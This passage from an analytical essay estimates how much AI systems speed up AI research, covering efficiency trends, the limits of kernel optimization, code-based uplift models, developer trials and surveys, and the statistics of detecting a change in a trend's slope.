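The move away from LSTMs can't explain the 6-fold estimate for 2023 to 2025, because Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute with Llama models, which are transformers. Companies can also compare against more recent methods. Davidson argues that they probably measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for growing compute to inflate the result. Mixture-of-experts models may still inflate it. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from these models grew with scale, with estimates of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰.

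Better data is a more likely source of recent gains. In the small models that Patel and Han trained, it contributed more than better model recipes did. Ho notes that capabilities rose in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than old inventions that help at larger scale. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP fits that view.

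If data now matters most, AI has a better chance of contributing through many modest improvements. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find much of this progress by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Some of those gains may not last in large models, though. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models because they can absorb text that would waste a small model's capacity.

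Conversely, an agent that tests new methods on small models can miss an improvement that becomes large only in a frontier run. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, for example, it would have seen almost no benefit from compute-optimal training.

### The ceiling on optimizations

Kernels and other optimizations for particular hardware have a limit that training methods don't. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, argues that such work can't keep producing exponential gains. It might speed up a careless first implementation 20-fold, and even many months later engineers might find another 3-fold speedup. But it can't give 10-fold after two years, 100-fold after four and 1,000-fold after six, because hardware utilization can't exceed 100% and a number format can't use less than one bit.

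Raising a run's utilization from 40% to the limit of 100% would give a log gain of 0.92, equal to about 91 savings of 1%, or half a year of progress at the 6-fold rate. The company could get that gain only once. Better use of the same chips therefore couldn't provide all 178 savings needed each year to double the trend, even in the first year.

Utilization hasn't risen steadily either. A commenter on Byrnes's article, who says Claude wrote most of the comment, listed utilization of 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for MegaScale in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Byrnes compares kernel engineers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Faster chips and larger clusters push utilization down, and engineers work to bring it back up. An outsider sees more chips every year at the same utilization,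 and attributes all of the growth to compute.

Byrnes also gives a rough breakdown of the fall in the cost of training a model to GPT-2's performance. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy's nanochat matched its performance seven years later for $73, a reduction of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 8-fold from better data and 2.5-fold from optimizations. These figures are guesses that fit the total. If they are right, optimizations contributed a log growth of 0.13 a year, about 7% of the log growth in the 6-fold yearly trend.

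The best reply to Byrnes is that a ceiling on utilization limits how far engineers can raise it, but not how much a company would lose if they stopped working on it. Suppose every new generation of chips lowers a company's utilization from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Each recovery is a log gain of 0.41. If a generation lasts two years, that is 0.20 a year, equivalent to about 20 savings of 1%. These gains can continue as long as the chips keep changing. Patel and Han make a similar argument about the past. They think much of the work on models and kernels mattered because it kept training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which made it possible to use larger amounts of compute at all.

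This reply shows that optimization can be worth far more than the change in utilization suggests, but not that AI will steepen the trend. If AI systems take over restoring utilization after each new chip, effective compute grows at the same rate as it would have with human engineers, and capability per FLOP doesn't change.

### Real gains that leave the slope unchanged

A single saving raises a laboratory's efficiency permanently, but it raises the growth rate only in the year of the discovery. Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and grows 6-fold a year, reaching 6, 36 and 216 at the end of the first three years. If an AI system finds a 1% saving in the middle of the second year, the values become 6, 36.4 and 218.2. Growth is then 6.06-fold in the second year and still 6-fold in the first and third.

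The same is true of large discoveries. A method that halved the compute needed would make the second year's growth 12-fold, but growth in the third year would still be 6-fold. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule had been running for more than a year by May 2025, so any boost it gave Google's growth came in 2024 or earlier. To change the slope, AI has to keep producing additional gains every year.

An AI-made gain may also replace one that people would have made soon afterward. Suppose an AI system finds a 1% saving on March 1, and the company's engineers would have found it on April 12. For those 42 days, the company's chips do 1% more useful work, equal to about ten extra hours of work by all of them. After April 12, efficiency is the same as it would have been without AI, and so is the efficiency growth for the year. An inventory of AI's contributions would still list the full 1%.

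Finding every improvement six weeks early wouldn't change the long-run slope either. It would shift the whole trend line six weeks earlier. The line becomes steeper only while the lead over the human schedule is growing. If AI extended that lead by six weeks every year, log growth would rise by 42/365, or 11.5%, from 1.79 to 2.00, and efficiency would grow 7.4-fold a year instead of 6-fold. This could happen, for example, if engineers used the time they saved to find later improvements sooner.

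Nobody can observe when engineers would have found something on their own, so it is hard to say how often replacement happens. In the nearest documented case, ordinary design software later found the same simplification that AlphaEvolve had made to a TPU circuit. History suggests that large gains are especially likely to be found anyway. Byrnes thinks researchers discovered compute-optimal training fairly soon after training runs became large enough for it to matter. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, someone would have found it eventually, because at 2026 scale even a badly built one would far outperform an LSTM.

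Replacement is probably less common for small, tedious improvements. For example, engineers might never have had time to tune many of the kernels that Meta's system writes.

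## Estimating the effect of AI-written research code

Research code can help researchers find every later improvement sooner, though unlike a faster kernel it saves no compute by itself. Suppose efficiency would grow 6-fold a year without AI, and AI makes research 1% faster. The extra log growth is about 0.018 a year. This is as much as AlphaEvolve's two measured savings at Google combined, and the gain recurs each year the speedup lasts. A 10% speedup would add ten times as much, so even a modest effect on the pace of research could outweigh every optimization that a company has named.

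The effect of AI-written research code is hard to measure because no laboratory runs the same research program both with and without AI. Outsiders have to infer it from what companies count, mainly lines of code. They first estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the effective output of a researcher's labor. They then use this to estimate the research speedup, the factor by which the laboratory's progress accelerates given its compute.

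### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic has published the most useful figures. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before the company's coding agent, Claude Code, came out in February 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. The news site Infobae reported from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

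The two percentages may not be comparable. In May, Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only merged lines that the company could trace to Claude. In any case, Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of productivity. If Claude wrote 80% of the same amount of code as before, engineers might have saved only some typing. The growth in code per engineer is more informative, although Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

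Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that AI leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this measure in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

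The 26% of work that Claude leads doesn't translate directly into a speedup. If that work had once taken 26% of people's time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1/0.74, or 1.35. But the tasks date from July 2026, so they include work that people took on only because Claude could do it, which saved no time. The calculation also leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%. And a Claude model may overestimate Claude's contribution.

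### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the 8-fold figure to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. (Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.) Kwa started from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β).

"Other work" includes choosing experiments, interpreting results, writing, and talking to colleagues. The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it to one half, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. If code rises 8-fold and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

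This is more than Amdahl's law allows. If coding takes half the time and every project needs a fixed amount of code, instant coding would only double the number of projects. The amount of code would also double, but Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much. They must be writing more code per project, for example by testing many versions of an idea where they once tested a few. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, this extra code increases research output with diminishing returns. Each doubling of code raises output by 41%.

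The formula also assumes a particular answer to how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 if the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula, and higher if one can easily replace the other. For other values of σ, Kwa uses two equations:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

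U is the researcher uplift, g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and M is the increase in code, which is 8. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g or σ, but M and σ together determine g, and therefore U.

The estimated uplift barely changes with σ. If σ is 0.5, code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, so researchers cut their coding time from 50% of their week to 17%. To write 8 times as much code in about a third of the time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast. The extra code adds little value, but they have much more time for everything else, and the uplift is 2.75. If σ is 2, code easily replaces other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time coding, and an hourly speedup of 4.8 is enough to explain the 8-fold increase. AI helps less with each hour of coding, but the extra code is more valuable, and the uplift is 2.91.

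These effects cancel because of a numerical coincidence. For σ close to 1, Kwa shows that

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1).

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = 7.39. The observed value, 8, is close to that, so the term is only 0.08.

The result depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, than on σ. The same 8-fold increase would give an uplift of 1.9 if that share were 30%, and 4.3 if it were 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β, and a survey of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time in 2024 would be more useful than further work on σ.

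Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up some code more than other code. Researchers can hand low-stakes code, such as a plotting script, to an AI, but they have to check high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run, carefully. In this version, the log of the speedup on high-stakes code is a third of that on low-stakes code. If researchers had divided their coding time equally between the two, the 8-fold total would imply a 22.6-fold speedup on low-stakes code, a 2.8-fold speedup on high-stakes code and an uplift of 2.5. Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code made up 30% to 90% of coding time, which gives uplifts of 2.3 to 2.7, and takes about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

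All these versions assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. There is some evidence for such help. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

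Claude's judgment did less well in another Anthropic test, which used 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had chosen the wrong direction. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the human's choice was good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The assumption that AI gives no help outside coding is therefore too strict, but these results give no reason to expect a large gain from AI judgment.

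### From researcher uplift to research speedup

A laboratory whose researchers are 2.83 times as productive doesn't make progress 2.83 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. A researcher who writes ten experiments in a day still has to wait for the cluster to run them. Kwa accounts for this with a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research:

research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

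With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 gives a research speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. The exponent on compute implies that a laboratory with a tenth of its present compute would progress at about 35% of its present speed. Researchers can estimate this exponent by asking how much slower their own work would be with a tenth of their compute. If they think it would be 2.5 times slower, for example, the exponent is the base-10 logarithm of 2.5, or 0.40.

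If a 1.8-fold research speedup raised the log growth of efficiency in proportion, a 6-fold yearly gain would become about 24-fold. That is probably too high, because a laboratory that works faster also runs out of easy ideas sooner. Even so, faster research could improve efficiency much more than a list of 1% savings.

Doubling research speed requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, which in Kwa's basic model corresponds to about 12 times as much code. Kwa points out that researchers can be more than twice as productive without the laboratory's progress doubling. This helps to reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 put AI's effect "well short of" a doubling of the overall pace of progress. The timing also matters, because the system card came out at the start of the quarter in which code reached 8 times its old level. In the previous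 quarter, code was at 5.8 times the old level, which gives a research speedup of 1.6.

Kwa estimates that compute triples every year, which by Greenblatt's rule makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. But compute was also growing in 2023 to 2025, when Ho and colleagues measured the 6-fold trend, so the trend already includes the effect of similar growth. Therefore, only speedup that comes through labor counts as AI's contribution.

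Greenblatt's rule is another Cobb-Douglas formula, so it assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for limited compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the limits that apply if it can't. They depend on a parameter ρ, which is 0 in the Cobb-Douglas case and more negative when the inputs are harder to substitute. With labor and compute weighted equally, unlimited labor could make progress at most 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, the value Epoch AI has used, and at most twice as fast if ρ is −1. Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. The choice of ρ matters little at moderate uplifts. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.83 gives a research speedup of 1.8 under the original rule, 1.7 if ρ is −0.4, and 1.6 if ρ is −1.

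Greenblatt's own estimate of AI's effect was much lower than the one Kwa reached a few months later. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which describes the start of April, before the announcement of Mythos Preview, Greenblatt guessed that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress sped up less because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is only part of what research needs, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data. These figures imply that AI sped up algorithmic progress, the part relevant to efficiency, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3.

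Greenblatt's 1.6 is an estimate of how much faster people would have to work to be just as happy without AI. Many engineers would report a higher number because they would estimate how long their current work would take without AI, which Greenblatt thinks might be 3 to 20 times as long. That overstates the benefit, because people have moved toward tasks that AI does well, many of which they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who used AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week hasn't gained a week if the dashboard was worth only an hour or two of their time.

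### Testing the model on 45-fold code

Kwa wrote before Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter figure. Applying the same two steps to each quarter gives the following estimates.

| Quarter | Code per engineer, relative to 2024 | Researcher uplift | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
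| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

The last row is hard to believe. It implies that the average researcher got 2.4 times as much done in the third quarter as in the second. A research speedup of 2.9 is also well above both figures reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026): METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and the 1.15- to 1.3-fold speedup that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

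The estimate now also depends heavily on how easily code can replace other work, because with M at 45, the bracket in Kwa's approximation is 3.4 instead of 0.08. Solving the two equations again gives these results.

| Elasticity σ | Uplift from 8-fold code | Uplift from 45-fold code | Hourly coding speedup needed for 45-fold | Share of time spent coding at 45-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550 | 4% |
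| 0.7 | 2.80 | 4.9 | 116 | 19% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 9.6 | 27 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23 | 96% |

By Greenblatt's rule, these uplifts correspond to research speedups of 2 to 4. Data on how researchers spend their time would narrow the range, because each value of σ implies a different share of time spent coding. Kwa suggests that Anthropic collect such data.

Every row also requires researchers to code much faster per hour. In the model, they spent half their time coding before AI, so they can at most double that time. A 45-fold increase in code therefore requires them to code at least 22.5 times as fast, even if they code all day. In July, Kwa thought it reasonable to assume that the true speedup was below 23. Either the speedup rose greatly within months, which is possible now that one engineer can direct many agents at once, or a line of code in the third quarter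 was worth much less than a line in 2024.

A line of code might be worth less partly because AI systems often write more lines than a person would for the same function. The best measurement comes from ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, who wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the 8-fold figure by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4-fold. With that figure, Kwa's version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, or a research speedup of about 1.4 to 1.5.

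Verbosity can't easily explain the later growth, though. Kwa notes that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was at 2.5 times the old level, and that newer models don't seem much wordier than older ones. The same argument applies to the rise from 8-fold to 45-fold, since Claude was writing over 80% of merged code before that rise began. The best counterargument, which Kwa also raises, is that nobody keeps the code from bloating when engineers no longer have time to read it.

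Low-value code is a more likely explanation. When code takes almost no effort to write, people write programs they would never have bothered with before. Kwa says METR staff have built a visualizer for the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were minor fixes that people said they would typically have put off. Some of this extra work helps customers but doesn't make training more efficient. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

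Kwa's formula accounts for some low-value code through diminishing returns, but it assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Under that assumption, the large amount of code they wrote is evidence that it was worth writing. It could equally be evidence that they write too much code, because coding with AI is fun, as Kwa admits, and a company that publishes totals for lines of code may encourage researchers to write more. The larger the increase in code, the more likely it becomes, relative to the first explanation, that researchers are writing too much.

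The research speedup would be 2 instead of 2.9 if only 28% of the lines were as valuable as earlier ones and the rest were worthless, because the 45-fold output would then contain only about 12 times as much useful code as in 2024. The speedup would have stayed at the second quarter's 1.8 if the useful share were about 18%. Neither share seems implausible for code that mostly comes from agents working on their own.

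Reviewing code takes time away from other work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude. People still have to deal with the rest. In Kwa's basic model, researchers do as much thinking and planning as before. If reviewing 45 times as much code cut that other work in half, the uplift would fall from 6.7 to 4.7 and the research speedup from 2.9 to about 2.3. Anthropic also reports having more new ideas and tools than it can pursue, which suggests that choosing among them now limits progress more than writing code does.

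Finally, code per engineer covers more than research. Anthropic's codebase includes products, and its contributor count includes anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. A product team that lets agents rewrite an application could raise the average a lot without affecting research. OpenAI draws a similar distinction in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it wrote that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics." In a November follow-up, OpenAI also tracked how researchers allocate their time and the capabilities of its models, both of which are better guides than code alone.

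The 45-fold figure is therefore weak evidence that research at Anthropic was nearly three times as fast. Low-value code and time spent on review also weaken the case for the earlier estimate of 1.8, since neither began in July. If the verbosity factor is 1.83 and half of the remaining lines are worthless, the second quarter's 8-fold increase shrinks to 2.2-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.5 and a research speedup of 1.2.

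### Trials and surveys of developers

A randomized trial avoids these problems by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on projects they already knew. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

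This is strong evidence about those developers and tools, but the tools were older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also shows that people can badly misjudge their own productivity, which affects every survey on the subject.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in a February update that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero effect, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

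METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made that worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

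Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours and the other five to two hours, saving 45% of the total time. If the developer submits only the first five to the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR therefore thinks the true effect was probably larger than its estimate. Some developers' recorded hours also did not match the work they had done, because they worked on another task while an agent was running.

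The second trial is still a rough check on the estimates from code. An 18% cut in task time means coding 1.22 times as fast. If coding is half of a researcher's work, that gives an uplift of 1.1 in Kwa's basic model, and the most favorable end of the interval gives 1.3. Anthropic's code output in the fourth quarter of 2025 implies 1.6. Selection could explain the gap, and so could Anthropic's staff using AI better than the average open-source developer, but part of it may come from measuring output in lines of code.

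Surveys avoid the problem of task selection but rely on people's own judgment. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work, and the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. METR also asked about the value of the work in three ways, such as how long equally valuable work would take without AI. The median multipliers for value were between 1.4 and 2. The difference between speed and value fits Greenblatt's point that people use AI for many tasks that matter less.

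Even the lower figures may be too high. The respondents were a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of 10-fold or more on at least two questions. METR could check the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

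The median respondent also estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025. In METR's first trial, under way that month, AI slowed developers down. The two groups differ, so both results could be right, but developers in the trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. They thought they were about 20% faster when they were 19% slower. If respondents in 2026 overestimated by the same factor, their reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains would correspond to real gains of 0.9- to 1.3-fold. People with another year's experience of AI may judge its effect better, so this range is closer to a pessimistic bound than a correction.

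Anthropic's internal poll has the same weakness. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, a true 4-fold uplift would have made research 2.1 times as fast, which conflicts with the company's statement a month later that AI was well short of doubling its pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Anthropic expects that the real uplift was somewhat lower than its staff reported. If its researchers had instead gained as much as the respondents to METR's survey said they had, research would have been 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

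## How large a contribution must be before the data can show it

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research at the leading laboratories run from about 1.2-fold to 1.8-fold. If efficiency growth rose in proportion, a 1.2-fold speedup would add 0.36 a year to the log growth of the 6-fold trend, and a 1.8-fold speedup would add 1.43. Either would steepen the trend, so in principle it should appear in data on efficiency over time. In practice the data are few and scattered, so a real change can stay hidden for years.

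### The error in a slope

Suppose an analyst plots the log efficiency of n models against their release dates and fits a straight line by least squares. The standard error of the slope is σ divided by the square root of Σ(t − t̄)², where σ is the typical distance of a model from the line, t is a model's date and t̄ is the average date. If the dates are spread evenly over T years, the sum is about nT²/12. Therefore

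standard error of slope ≈ σ√12 / (T√n).

Doubling the length of the period, T, halves the error, while doubling the number of models, n, reduces it by only 29%. A longer period usually contains more models too. If models are released at a steady rate, doubling T also doubles n, which cuts the error by almost two-thirds.

A change of pace is the difference between two slopes, one before the break and one after. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two slopes' squared standard errors. By convention, a change is statistically significant if it is larger than two of its standard errors. Noise alone produces a change that large about one time in twenty.

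### A worked example

Much of the scatter σ in the formula comes from errors in public estimates of training compute. If nine in ten of the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" are within a factor of three, their errors have a standard deviation of about 0.67 in log units. Capability scores add some noise too. In the simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues use a scatter of 0.05 capability units, which is about 0.3 in log efficiency by their estimate of how capability rises with compute. The two sources together give 0.73, so 0.7 is a reasonable round value for σ. At that value, a typical model lies a factor of two above or below the line.

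Suppose also that eight usable models come out each year and that the analyst has two years of data from before the break. The error of the earlier slope is 0.7 × 3.46 / (2 × √16), or 0.30. One year after the break, the error of the later slope is 0.7 × 3.46 / (1 × √8), or 0.86. The combined error is 0.91, so the detection threshold is about 1.8 a year. That is as large as the log growth of the 6-fold trend, so the analyst could detect an acceleration only if log growth doubled, to about 36-fold a year.

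After two years, each slope has an error of 0.30, and the threshold falls to 0.86, about half the trend. The table also includes a case with a scatter of 0.3, for an analyst who knows exactly how much compute each model used.

| Time since the break | Threshold, σ = 0.7 | Yearly gain that would stand out | Threshold, σ = 0.3 | Yearly gain that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.9 | 800-fold | 2.1 | 49-fold |
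| 1 year | 1.8 | 37-fold | 0.78 | 13-fold |
| 2 years | 0.86 | 14-fold | 0.37 | 8.7-fold |
| 3 years | 0.69 | 12-fold | 0.30 | 8.1-fold |

By these figures, an outside analyst would need about 15 months to see the slope change caused by a research speedup of 1.8. The change caused by a speedup of 1.2 would never become visible, because the earlier slope is estimated from two years of data and the error in that estimate keeps the threshold above 0.6 however long the analyst waits.

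A contribution worth 1% of the trend, or an extra 0.018 a year, is too small to detect in practice. At this level of scatter, detecting it would take about 26 years of data on each side of the break, and the underlying trend would have to stay perfectly steady throughout.

The thresholds also somewhat understate how large a change must be to be detected reliably. A true change equal to the threshold has only a 50% chance of measuring above it, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance, the change after one year would have to be 2.6 instead of 1.8. The formula also treats each model's error as independent, but models built from the same pretrained network tend to lie on the same side of the line, so eight releases may provide only as much information as four or five independent ones.

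### What better data can do

The threshold is proportional to the scatter, σ, so halving σ halves the threshold, as would having four times as many models. A laboratory's own data has less scatter because the laboratory knows how much compute it used. It also has more data points because the laboratory can score unreleased models and intermediate versions. The laboratory can date each one by when training finished.

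A laboratory can measure efficiency directly by training a small model with this month's recipe and comparing it with last year's at the same compute. Suppose these monthly measurements were accurate to 5%. With two years of them on each side of a break, the detection threshold would be 0.05 a year, or about 3% of the trend. Gains of 1% would still be too small to detect in the aggregate trend, although the laboratory could easily confirm each one by timing a run with and without it.

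Uneven progress also limits what the data can show. If the 6-fold trend consists of about ten 1.2-fold improvements a year that arrive at random, their number varies by about three from year to year, and log growth varies by about 0.57 by chance. Comparing one year with the previous two would then have a threshold of about 1.4 in log growth, even without measurement error. A good year at one laboratory may therefore be due to chance.

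METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, but its estimate of how much progress there had sped up was still uncertain. It estimated that the speed had doubled, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

### Waiting for the trend to bend

AI contributions that are too small to see in the data today may grow. In an invented scenario, AI now adds 0.017 a year to log growth in efficiency, as much as AlphaEvolve's two measured savings at Google, and that amount doubles every six months. AI's contribution would reach a tenth of the 6-fold annual trend after 1.7 years and equal the whole trend after 3.4 years. The effect would be slow to appear in aggregate data, because after 1.7 years AI's total contribution would be a 12% gain in efficiency, or 24 days of ordinary progress.

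Suppose an analyst with the public data of the worked example repeatedly compares the latest two years with the two years before them. The difference would first reach two standard errors after about 3.7 years. By then AI would be adding 3.0 a year, 1.7 times as much as people do, and efficiency would be growing more than 100-fold a year. With less noisy internal data (σ = 0.3), the difference would reach two standard errors only about seven months earlier, because most of the growth comes at the end.

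Anyone who waits for the aggregate trend to bend before taking AI's contribution seriously would therefore wait until AI contributed more than people. Waiting is easier to defend if AI's contribution grows more slowly. If it doubled once a year, it would take 3.4 years to reach a tenth of the trend and 6.7 years to equal it, which leaves more time to react. But during the first two years, nobody could use the aggregate trend to distinguish this slower growth from the faster case.

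The same delay affects company safety policies. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the rate of progress expected without significant AI contributions, and it applies if the company either observes or expects that rate. Including expected progress is important because, by the calculation above, an outside observer would need about a year to confirm a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed this threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. That same week, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

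### How analysts test for a break

The simplest test is whether two joined line segments fit the data better than one line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this test to the public capabilities index from December 2021 to December 2025, using only the 17 of 149 models that set a new record when they came out. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates and kept the one with the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The index rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a ratio of 1.85.

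To test whether the bend justified the extra complexity, Epoch compared the two models on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each added parameter. The bent line scored better, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1, and did so in 90% of resampled datasets. The evidence for a bend is therefore fairly good, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speedup runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The bend nearly doubles the trend and has more than a year and a half of data after it. The slope-error formula implies that a change of about this size should be visible.

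A closer fit can be misleading, because a flexible curve will follow noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted later models. It compared eight: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with a break, and five curves that steepen smoothly, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on the models of the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated both steps. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, tests each curve only on data later than the data used to fit it, as in a real forecast.

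Epoch ran the comparison on four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning code. It prepared each series in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies. To test the rankings, it removed single models, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

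The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with a one-time jump when reasoning models appeared and a trend two to three times as steep afterward. Several smoothly steepening curves predicted almost as well on any one measure, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular pattern of acceleration. Epoch also warns that the three measures lean toward mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning.

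A single straight line predicted WeirdML V2 best, possibly because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the comparison has little power to detect an acceleration. In the worked example, shortening both periods from two years to one raises the threshold from 0.86 to 2.4, well over the size of the whole trend. The trend could easily double in a series that short and still look straight, so the WeirdML result is weak evidence against an acceleration.

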